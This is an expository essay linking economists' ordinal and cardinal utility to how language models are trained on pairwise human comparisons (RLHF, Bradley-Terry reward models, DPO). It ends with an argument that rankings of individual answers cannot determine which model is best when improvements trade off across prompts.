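# Preference orderings as objectives for AI training, and what they cannot specify

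## Preference orderings, utility functions and training on comparisons

In economics, a utility function assigns a number to each option a person might choose, with higher numbers for the options the person prefers. The numbers only rank the options. They don't indicate how happy an option would make the person or whether it would do them any good. Companies that build language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, use a similar idea in training. They show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, fit a numerical score to the answers, and adjust the model so that its responses score higher. This is called preference learning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

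Training an AI on people's preferences raises two questions. The first is whether a ranking contains enough information to serve as an objective, the quantity that training tries to increase. The second is whether such training raises an old dispute in economics, over whether economists may take people's preferences as given without any theory of what is good for them. Some people would train on preferences as they are. Others would add information about how strongly people hold them, aim at people's well-being, or replace preferences with standards that the people affected have agreed on.

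### Orderings and the numbers that record them

A preference compares two things from somebody's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts this with calling a thing good, which involves no comparison, and with calling one thing better than another in some impersonal sense.

A person weakly prefers X to Y, written $X \succsim Y$, if they regard X as at least as good as Y. They strictly prefer X to Y if $X \succsim Y$ holds and $Y \succsim X$ does not. They are indifferent if both hold. Their ranking is complete if at least one of $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim X$ holds for every pair of options. It is transitive if $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$ together imply $X \succsim Z$. A preference ordering is a ranking with both properties. Real people's preferences are sometimes incomplete or cyclic, but most of the theory starts by assuming completeness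 and transitivity.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a tablecloth and receives three responses. Response A explains a correct method clearly, B gives the same method in a rambling way, and C is wrong. The user ranks A over B and B over C. A utility function for this ranking is any assignment of numbers $u$ to the responses such that $u(X) \geq u(Y)$ exactly when $X \succsim Y$. Both (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) qualify. Utilities in the economist's sense represent only the order of the responses, so the 100 does not show that A is far better than the other two.

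The same is true of any increasing transformation. Let $f$ be a function that always gives a larger output for a larger input, such as doubling, cubing, or stretching the top of the scale. Then $f(u(X)) \geq f(u(Y))$ exactly when $u(X) \geq u(Y)$, so the new numbers put every pair in the same order as the old ones. Economists call this kind of information ordinal, meaning that it covers which option a person prefers but not by how much.

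For a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls the ordinal representation theorem. Given such a ranking, one utility function scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself, which gives 3, 2 and 1 for the three responses. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is also at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as, so X's score is no lower. If X is strictly better, X's score counts X itself and Y's does not, so X's score is higher. Completeness means that every pair is ranked, so the scores reproduce the whole ranking. Conversely, any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive, so no assignment of numbers can represent a ranking that has gaps or cycles. Infinite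 sets need a further condition, but there are only finitely many responses of limited length in a fixed vocabulary.

Ordinal utilities do not support averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two gambles, each a coin flip between two prizes. The prizes have utilities 2 and 4 in the first gamble, and 0 and 5 in the second. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four prizes in the same order, so the new numbers are just as legitimate, but the averages are now 3 and 5 and the second gamble looks better. Ranking risky options by their average utility therefore requires utilities that represent more than the order of the prizes.

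### From pleasure to a record of preference

Before the twentieth century, economists largely agreed that people act in pursuit of pleasure, and they used "utility" to mean the quantity of pleasure. On this view, a person preferred X to Y because X gave them more pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this began to change with criticisms by Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Pareto argued that because nobody had an accurate procedure for measuring pleasure, social scientists should consider only which option ranks higher. Preference became the basic notion, and utility became a way to represent it.

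John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen took this further in 1934. They wanted to remove utility with meaningful magnitudes from economics, to rid the subject of the doctrine that people act for pleasure. They still thought of preferences as evaluations that people really make. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to drop that idea too and define preference by choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Economists have mostly not accepted Samuelson's proposal, and the view that preferences are mental rankings now appears to dominate.

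Preference orderings are enough to explain what people buy. A shopper's purchases depend only on how the shopper ranks the bundles within the budget, so any utility function that represents that ranking predicts the same purchases. Orderings are less adequate for welfare economics, which judges whether a policy makes people better off. If a policy helps one group and hurts another, orderings alone do not show whether the gains are larger than the losses.

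In the usual history, as given in Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists*, early economists treated utility as measurable from about 1870 to 1910, and the turn to orderings ran from about 1900 to Hicks's *Value and Capital* in 1939. The historian of economics Ivan Moscati disputes part of this. He argues in *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* that cardinal utility in today's sense entered economics during the turn to orderings, and grew out of a discussion that Pareto himself had begun. Pareto had raised the possibility that people can rank transitions as well as options, for instance by judging that going from C to B is a bigger improvement than going from B to A. Economists now use "cardinal" for numbers that carry this kind of information about the size of the steps. Cardinal utility in this sense measures strength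 of preference and need not have anything to do with pleasure.

### What lotteries add

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used lotteries to measure the size of the steps between ranked options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the method with three holidays. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and we vary the probability until they are indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4, which is again three quarters of the way.

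Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, there is a utility function $u$ such that the person weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility (the average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities) is at least as high. The first two conditions are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. The fourth, independence, requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. Any other function $u'$ that represents the preferences in this way has the form $u' = a\,u + b$, with $a$ positive. The ordering of lotteries therefore fixes utility up to a choice of zero and unit, like temperature in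 Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The scores (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) rank responses A, B and C in the same order, but as von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities they represent different preferences over lotteries. Someone with utilities (3, 2, 1) is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C. Someone with utilities (100, 2, 1) is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability 1/99 and C otherwise.

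The theorem's utility function summarises choices among gambles, and treating it as anything more requires a further argument. Its zero is arbitrary, so an option has no utility by itself. The numbers also can't be compared between people. Two travellers can rank every holiday and lottery the same way even though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, Cardiff is a dream come true for one and the best of a bad lot for the other. Some of the theory's founders also refused to treat the numbers as measures of strength of preference when no risk is involved. *Expected utility* (2002) quotes Leonard Savage's warning against confusing them with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and Kenneth Arrow's description of cardinal utility under certainty as "a meaningless concept".

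### From comparisons to a reward

Machine-learning researchers adopted this tradition's assumption that a single number per option can represent what people prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find this assumption in most approaches to making AI systems act on human values, including RLHF. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem justifies assigning such numbers in theory, but doubts that human feedback meets the theorem's conditions.

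Researchers turned to comparisons because, for many tasks, nobody can write down a good score by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and pick the better clip. Each choice took three to five seconds, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

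Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They first had about 40 contractors write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which produced the starting model. In the simplest version of the comparison step, the model writes two responses to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses at once; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The annotators were not the users who had written the prompts, so they had to infer what the user wanted and choose accordingly, taking truthfulness and harm into account. They agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

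Training usually uses only the winner and loser of each pair, though some companies collect more detail. According to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Anthropic's early annotators marked how much better one response was on an eight-point scale, but almost every developer reduces such marks to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Christiano and colleagues let annotators mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, in which case they dropped the pair.

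The next step turns wins and losses into numbers, by way of a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the responses, and $r$ for the reward, the number that the procedure is trying to find. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

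where the left side is the probability that an annotator chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

If one response has reward 1.5 and another has reward 0.5, the model predicts that annotators choose the higher-scoring one with probability $e^{1.5}/(e^{1.5} + e^{0.5})$, which is about 4.48/(4.48 + 1.65), or 73 percent. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73 percent, because only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, 2 gives 88 percent and 4 gives 98 percent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists know the formula as a logit model of choice.

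The formula assumes that people usually choose the response with the higher reward and make fewer mistakes as the gap in reward widens. Christiano and colleagues found the second assumption too optimistic because people make careless mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so their model includes a 10 percent chance that the annotator answers at random.

The reward model is a neural network, often a copy of the starting model with its output changed, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ averaged over all the comparisons, where $r_w$ is the reward of the response that won and $r_l$ that of the response that lost. A pair adds about 0.31 to the total if the winner's reward is 1 higher than the loser's, and about 1.31 if it is 1 lower. Fitting therefore raises the rewards of winners and lowers those of losers, and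 pairs that the network has in the wrong order have the most effect. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted about 72 percent of the choices of annotators who had supplied their training data, and just under 70 percent of the choices of annotators who had not.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt. Developers therefore set the zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scale so that the contractors' own written answers scored zero on average.

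### Training against the reward, and DPO

The last stage adjusts the language model so that its responses earn more reward, without letting it wander too far from where it started. In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when both models give every response the same probability, and grows as their probabilities diverge. Developers include the penalty because the reward model has only learned from responses like those of the starting model. Its scores are unreliable for other kinds of responses, so a model trained to maximize them can end up with high rewards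 for bad answers. The penalty also keeps the model from giving one high-scoring answer over and over.

This problem has an exact solution in theory. The best model gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which shifts the starting model's probabilities towards responses with high reward. Rawat works through a small case with two options, which can be treated as two responses to a prompt. The starting model gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, their rewards are 1 and −0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Multiplying 0.6 by $e^{2}$ and 0.4 by $e^{-1}$ gives 4.43 and 0.147. After rescaling to sum to one, the probabilities are about 0.97 and 0.03.

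Real language models have too many possible responses for anyone to do this sum directly. Ouyang and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly has the model write responses, scores them with the reward model and slightly adjusts the probabilities. On their test prompts, annotators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

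Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, usually known as DPO. They took the exact solution and turned it around. If the best model is the starting model tilted by the reward, then one can read the reward off the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant, a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The resulting formula for the annotator's choice contains the language model's probabilities and no separate reward. Developers can then fit the language model directly to the comparisons by minimising the same loss as for a reward model, with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$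 in place of the reward.

In Rawat's example, the log-ratios for the two options, multiplied by $\beta$, are about 0.24 and −1.26. The original rewards were 1 and −0.5, but both pairs differ by 1.5, and the comparisons could determine only that difference.

DPO keeps the penalty too, although its loss has no penalty term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint enters through the starting model in the denominator. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, in tasks such as summarisation and dialogue, and it did at least as well as the longer procedure. DPO does away with the separate reward model but, like the longer procedure, still assumes that annotators choose as Bradley and Terry's formula predicts.

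### Comparisons beside checkable answers

Developers now also train models on rewards that need no annotator. When a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem or a piece of code with tests, the reward can record whether the response passed. Lambert said in a 2026 lecture that developers turn to preferences "when there is no right answer". His example is a pair of poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he had two chatbots write in February 2025. No program can check which poem is better, which of two explanations is clearer or which tone is kinder.

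Training on comparisons overlaps with training on checkable tasks. Developers build some comparison data from such tasks, by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, or a response that follows an instruction to write only in lowercase with one that ignores it. Lambert reports that in these narrow domains, such pairs can work better than pairs that someone has judged for quality. Developers can also replace the human annotator with a language model, which chooses between responses using its own judgment or a written list of principles. Rawat notes that this makes it hard to say whose preferences the comparisons express.

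Rawat, writing in March 2026, still calls RLHF "the predominant method for aligning large language models". It is harder to say how much of a current model's training relies on comparisons, because developers publish very little of their preference data or how they collected it. There is a market for human comparisons. Lambert puts a typical data contract at around $500,000, and reports that in 2026 Arena, a company that has people compare models' responses side by side, was earning revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year. Lambert also thinks the purpose has shifted from matching human preferences to making models more effective.

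The reward is learned from ordinal data, since an annotator who picks A over B does not say by how much, but it behaves more like a cardinal utility because the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter. If the three tablecloth responses have rewards (3, 2, 1), the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators choose A over B 73 percent of the time. If the rewards are (100, 2, 1), it predicts that they practically always choose A. The gaps also affect training. With $\beta$ at 1 and a starting model that gives the three responses equal probability, rewards of (3, 2, 1) lead to a model that answers with A about two thirds of the time, B about a quarter and C the rest. Rewards of (100, 2, 1) lead to a model that answers with A practically every time.

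The reward is closer in form to von Neumann and Morgenstern's cardinal utility, with an arbitrary zero and meaningful differences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive differences in utility from what a person would risk to obtain the better option, but annotators are not asked to choose between lotteries. The Bradley-Terry model derives differences in reward from how often annotators choose one response over the other, which may not measure how much better the response is.

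## The case for taking preferences as they are

Many economists accept that utility records so little. They take people's rankings as given, work out what follows from them, and leave people to decide for themselves what is worth wanting. Lionel Robbins described this in 1932 as a division of labour. Decancq, in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, quotes his remark that why people value particular things is "a question we do not discuss" and belongs to psychologists, or perhaps physiologists. A developer who takes the same view trains a model on the comparisons people make, without correcting them to fit a theory of what is good for people.

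### Recording a preference and benefiting a person

People who defend this neutrality about well-being often conflate two claims. The first is that utility merely records preference, so saying that a salad has higher utility for Norma than a sandwich means only that she prefers it. The second is that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off, so Norma is better off if she gets the salad.

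The claim about recording is a convention about what a word means. It implies nothing about how well Norma's life goes, so nothing that happens to her after lunch could refute it. The claim about benefit is substantive and could be false. Economists need it, or something close to it, when they recommend a policy because it gives people more of what they prefer. According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), neoclassical economists do this as standard practice and use preference satisfaction as their main criterion for judging outcomes.

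*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim 2016), the source of the Norma example, sets out three premises that lead from choice to welfare: that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, that coherent, stable preferences govern our judgments, and that when we choose, we follow those preferences and seek to benefit ourselves. Anyone who accepts all three can answer the hard question of whether Norma is better off with the salad by asking whether she would choose it, which evidence can settle.

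The claim about benefit also has stronger and weaker versions. The strongest is that a person's well-being consists in the satisfaction of their preferences, whatever those are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few people defend this version. A weaker one is that preferences are usually the best available guide to what is good for someone. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare economics needs only this kind of evidential link. Bernheim accepts that economists' notion of welfare may fall short of a philosophical ideal, provided it captures important aspects of well-being and economists can apply it.

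In preference learning, a reward model's scores only summarise which responses annotators chose. A company that presents the trained model as good for its users is also claiming that training on those choices benefits users, and it needs some argument for that claim.

### What outsiders can observe

Pareto worked with rankings because nobody could measure pleasure accurately. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, made a related argument against economists who hoped to rebuild their subject on brain research. They argued that economists' evidence is what people choose, and that a theory of choice doesn't describe what happens in the brain when people choose. Decancq notes that Gul and Pesendorfer even equate maximising utility with choosing. They did, however, allow that findings from psychology might be useful to economists.

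Infante and colleagues point out that people's reports of how happy they are shift with context, just as their choices do. When people judge their satisfaction with life as a whole, the weight they give to each part of it depends on what they happen to be thinking about. An economist who distrusts choices because they shift with context therefore can't escape the problem by switching to reported happiness.

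Developers can record that an annotator picked one explanation over another, and a second annotator can repeat the comparison. They have no comparable record of how much the explanation helped the person who asked for it. This is a sound reason to collect comparisons, but a much weaker reason to disregard the benefit to that person, which can matter a great deal even if nobody knows how to measure it.

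### Who knows best

Bernheim gives two reasons for deferring to people's own judgments about what benefits them. The first, from classical liberalism, is that my views about my life take precedence because it is my life. The second is that experience is private. For example, Norma knows how she feels after eating a salad, and other people can only make educated guesses.

Psychologists and behavioural economists have documented many ways in which people choose badly, which seems to undercut the second reason. Bernheim replies with another story about Norma. She must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both some time ago, but now misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she picks the yellow box and gets the fruit she likes least. Her mistake about the box doesn't show that anything was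 wrong with her judgment about fruit. We can only tell that she chose the wrong box by relying on her own ranking of the fruit.

Bernheim distinguishes direct judgments, which concern the things people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, which concern the means to those things. He argues that research on bad decisions has exposed errors only in indirect judgments, and that an analyst who objects to someone's direct judgment is disagreeing with that person about what makes a good life. He therefore adopts a qualified neutrality, deferring to choices that people make with a correct understanding of what they are choosing. A critic could answer that nearly all choices are about means, and that people reason so poorly about means that hardly any choice deserves deference. Bernheim thinks the evidence points to problems in limited areas rather than a general defect.

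The same distinction applies to chatbots. Suppose the user with the wine-stained tablecloth prefers response C, which gives the wrong method, because it sounds confident. The user wants a clean tablecloth, so this is the same mistake Norma made about the boxes. But if the user prefers a short answer to a long one, knowing what each contains, a developer has little basis for overruling them. The argument from self-knowledge is weaker when the person comparing the responses is not the person who asked, as with Ouyang and colleagues' annotators.

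### The authority to overrule

Even someone who doubts that people know their own interests may hesitate to let anyone else rank ways of living for them. Decancq mentions the main alternative, a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's ten components of a flourishing life. It is unclear how to weigh the ten against one another, or what to do about people who have a different idea of a good life, and whoever decides these questions decides them for everybody. For example, a developer that trained its model to steer users towards learning and away from entertainment would be making such a ranking for people who never agreed to it.

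Evidence that people are inconsistent does not give a planner the authority to correct their choices. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. Those who chose in the afternoon picked more unhealthy snacks. The time of day when someone fills in a form is hardly a good reason to want a different snack next week, so something has gone wrong, but the experiment does not show whether the apple or the Mars bar is the mistake. A planner who decides in favor of the apple is relying on a view about health that the inconsistency did not provide.

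Advocates of intervention often accept part of this. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want governments and firms to "nudge" people towards better choices, describe their aim as making people better off "as judged by themselves". They also raise a difficulty for neutrality. In their example, customers at a cafeteria tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently, and the director has to put something in that position. If the display determines what customers choose, telling the director to give them what they would have chosen anyway gives her no guidance. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should arrange the food in the way she thinks best for the customers.

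Bernheim's framework is more deferential. Where a person's choices conflict and each deserves respect, he keeps the conclusions that all the choices support and leaves the rest open. If someone would accept anywhere from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put, then owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them, and the economist does not pick a number within that range. This keeps the planner's opinions out of the evaluation. But a range may not be enough for the cafeteria director, who still has to decide which food to put first.

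*Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends a working presumption in favour of respecting informed choices, which others can rebut by showing that the choices make people's lives go badly, for example by leading to an early death with too little in return. The liberal argument supports more deference, because if people are entitled to run their own lives, that is a reason to respect their preferences even when satisfying them does no good. Someone who relies on this argument doesn't need to claim that satisfying preferences benefits people, at least for choices that affect nobody else.

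### Agreement without a shared theory

Suppose three people disagree about what makes a life go well. One thinks it is pleasure, another knowledge and friendship, and a third obedience to God. They are unlikely to agree on which goods a government or a chatbot should promote. They might still agree that each should get help with their own projects, on their own terms, because each has more to lose from having someone else's theory imposed on them than to gain from imposing their own.

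Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) make this case for machine learning in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They call their approach, in which a system learns a reward from a user's feedback, "agnostic to the ethical paradigm". Given enough feedback, they argue, the same method should work whatever the user wants and whichever laws or social norms apply. A utilitarian and a Kantian could each use the same software to get a model that fits their own judgments.

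People can agree on the procedure most easily when each person's feedback affects only that person. Leike and colleagues consider one AI and one user, setting aside whose preferences a system should follow and how to trade off those of different users. A developer who trains a single model for everybody has to answer those questions. The procedure also isn't neutral, because someone who believes people should get what is good for them, whether they like it or not, has no reason to accept it.

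### Recognising what nobody can define

The researchers who brought comparisons into AI training mostly wanted to solve a practical problem. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it. They gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Nobody knows quite how to write "a well-scrambled egg" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, but most people can tell which of two attempts went better. A robot trained on a rough approximation of that function might satisfy the formula and still scramble the egg badly.

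Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on simulated robots whose tasks already had a written score, which they hid from the learning system. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method did nearly as well as ordinary training on the score. For one four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than comparisons computed from the score, apparently because the contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The score also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less effective. The researchers then turned to behaviour that had no score. The backflip took 900 comparisons, and 800 were enough to teach another simulated robot to move forward on one leg.

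They also found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than scores. The machine-learning argument resembles Pareto's, in that both are arguments for using judgments people can make reliably instead of quantities they can't reliably judge. But Pareto's difficulty was that an observer could not measure someone else's pleasure, whereas in the robot's case even the person who wants the backflip can't write down what they want.

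Leike and colleagues stated two assumptions behind this. The first is that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough, even if they have no precise definition. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it turned one game in its favour with a move that no human would have recommended. If people can judge results they could not have produced, training on their judgments can take a model beyond what they could teach it by example. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it.

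In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues applied the idea to a chatbot at Anthropic. They mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and wrote that their goal was not to define the words. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people can easily show what they think but would struggle to turn it into rules a program could apply. In one test, annotators preferred the resulting model's responses to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time.

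Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, but they still had to choose those two qualities themselves and decide how to combine the annotators' judgments. They collected comparisons for each quality separately, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting preferences on the other. For example, a refusal may be the more harmless response but the less helpful one.

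This argument does not depend on the claim that satisfying preferences benefits people. The backflip did not affect anyone's well-being, and the comparisons were a way to communicate an objective. They would work equally well if the objective were users' well-being, provided that annotators could recognise it.

### How far alignment research relies on preferences

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, studied what researchers mean by aligning AI with human values. They began with four influential papers, including those of Christiano, Ouyang, Bai and their colleagues, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They ranked these by citation count, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

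By Smart and colleagues' count, 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 percent, while 9 percent started from principles. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87 percent, and 91 percent did not specify whose values they referred to. Smart and colleagues regard this as a failing and argue that the field has adopted an economic theory of value without examining it. They quote Leike and colleagues' remark about ethical paradigms as an example of treating values as universal.

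A paper may leave values undefined out of carelessness, or because its authors decided, as Bai and colleagues did, that defining them was not their job. The count does not distinguish between these cases, so it is also consistent with the more charitable explanation.

The sample also probably overstates how much alignment research relies on preferences. At least three of the four starting papers are about training on human comparisons, so the papers that cite them will tend to be about that too. Smart and colleagues say that their result for utility maximisation is unsurprising, because utility maximisation is built into RLHF. They do not claim that the sample is complete, and it stops in 2024.

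Two readers agreed 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined value, which is only modestly better than chance given how often the answer was no. They agreed about 86 percent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85 percent, but their figures for individual questions average about 70. The survey is good evidence that highly cited work descended from these four papers usually substitutes preferences for values, but its exact percentages deserve less weight.

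### When a ranking is enough

Besides showing that preferences are the right thing to consult, a defender of neutrality has to show that a ranking, with no information about strength of preference, is enough to determine which model a developer should build. It is enough if the model can choose its answer to each prompt separately and the total value is the sum of the values of the answers.

Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the prompts and $y_i$ for the model's answer to $x_i$. The second condition is that the value of the model is

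$$U = r(x_1, y_1) + r(x_2, y_2) + \dots + r(x_n, y_n)$$

for some function $r$. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that a person's preferences among language models have this form exactly when they meet the four conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on preferences among lotteries. Their version allows the model to answer at random, in which case each $r$ is averaged over the possible answers.

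Now let $y_i^*$ be the answer that the person ranks highest for prompt $x_i$. Any $r$ that fits the rankings must satisfy $r(x_i, y_i^*) \geq r(x_i, y_i)$ for every other answer $y_i$. Adding up these inequalities gives

$$r(x_1, y_1^*) + \dots + r(x_n, y_n^*) \;\geq\; r(x_1, y_1) + \dots + r(x_n, y_n).$$

So the model that gives the top-ranked answer to every prompt is at least as good as any other. The proof uses only the order of the answers, so the result holds for every utility function that fits the rankings. Choosing answers at random can't improve on that model, because an average is never higher than the highest value in it.

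The first of two example prompts is the question about the tablecloth, with responses ranked A over B over C. In the second, a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Response D correctly warns that they are not, and E misses the danger, so the user ranks D over E. A model that gives one response to each prompt has six possible combinations. The table gives the total value of each under three sets of utilities, all of which fit both rankings.

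| Answers | A=3, B=2, C=1; D=2, E=1 | A=100, B=2, C=1; D=2, E=1 | A=3, B=2, C=1; D=100, E=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 5 | 102 | 103 |
| A and E | 4 | 101 | 4 |
| B and D | 4 | 4 | 102 |
| B and E | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C and D | 3 | 3 | 101 |
| C and E | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A and D rank first in every column, even though the columns differ widely on whether the stain or the medicine matters more. A developer who can build a model that answers with A and D doesn't need to know which column is right. How often users send each prompt doesn't matter either, because multiplying all of one prompt's values by a thousand doesn't change its best answer.

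The information also takes little effort to collect, at least if annotators are consistent. An annotator can find the best of nine responses without scoring any of them, by comparing two, keeping the winner, comparing it with the next, and so on, for a total of eight comparisons.

The argument requires only that replacing an answer with a higher-ranked one, while leaving the others unchanged, never makes the whole worse. This is a weaker condition than the value of the whole being the sum of the values of the answers, but it can still fail. If two colleagues ask a chatbot for two halves of the same program, the best version of each half may depend on how the model wrote the other, and a separate ranking for each prompt would not capture that dependence.

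A ranking of whole models would avoid that problem, because the developer could always build the highest-ranked model available. But annotators would find it very hard to produce. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that one person might need weeks to decide between two leading chatbots. Developers therefore collect rankings of answers, which identify the best model only if that model can give the top answer to every prompt. If limits on training rule out A and D together, the developer may have to choose between A with E and B with D, and which is better varies across the table's three columns.

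## The case that a ranking of answers leaves the objective undetermined

Suppose that limits on training leave only two possible models. AE gives the clear cleaning advice but misses the dangerous drug interaction, while BD gives the rambling cleaning advice and the correct warning. Most people would choose BD, because a poisoned user matters more than a stained tablecloth. But the rankings show only that A beats B and that D beats E, so each model gives the higher-ranked answer to one prompt.

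The feasible models are those that training can reach, given the network's limited capacity and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When improving the answer to one prompt means giving up an improvement on another, the developer needs to know how much each improvement matters.

### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only rankings of answers can always find the best feasible model. A method here is any procedure that takes comparisons and a set of feasible models and returns one of those models, so the result covers both RLHF and DPO. The result doesn't depend on disagreement among people, because all the preferences belong to one person, the developer. It also holds for any number of comparisons.

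The proof needs only two feasible models, which give the same answers except on two prompts. The first model is better on one of these prompts and the second model is better on the other. Two developers can agree about which answers are better on every prompt and still prefer different models, because they disagree about which of the two prompts matters more. Annotators who faithfully applied either developer's rankings would produce the same comparisons, so a method that learns from those comparisons would return the same model for both developers, and it would be the wrong model for one of them. Choosing by coin toss would give each developer the wrong model half the time.

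For the tablecloth and the medicines, let A and B be worth 3 and 2, and let D and E be worth $2w$ and $w$, where $w$ is a positive number that represents how much the medicine prompt matters. Every positive $w$ gives the same two rankings, A over B and D over E. But AE is worth $3 + w$ and BD is worth $2 + 2w$, so BD is better if $w$ is above 1 and AE is better if it is below 1.

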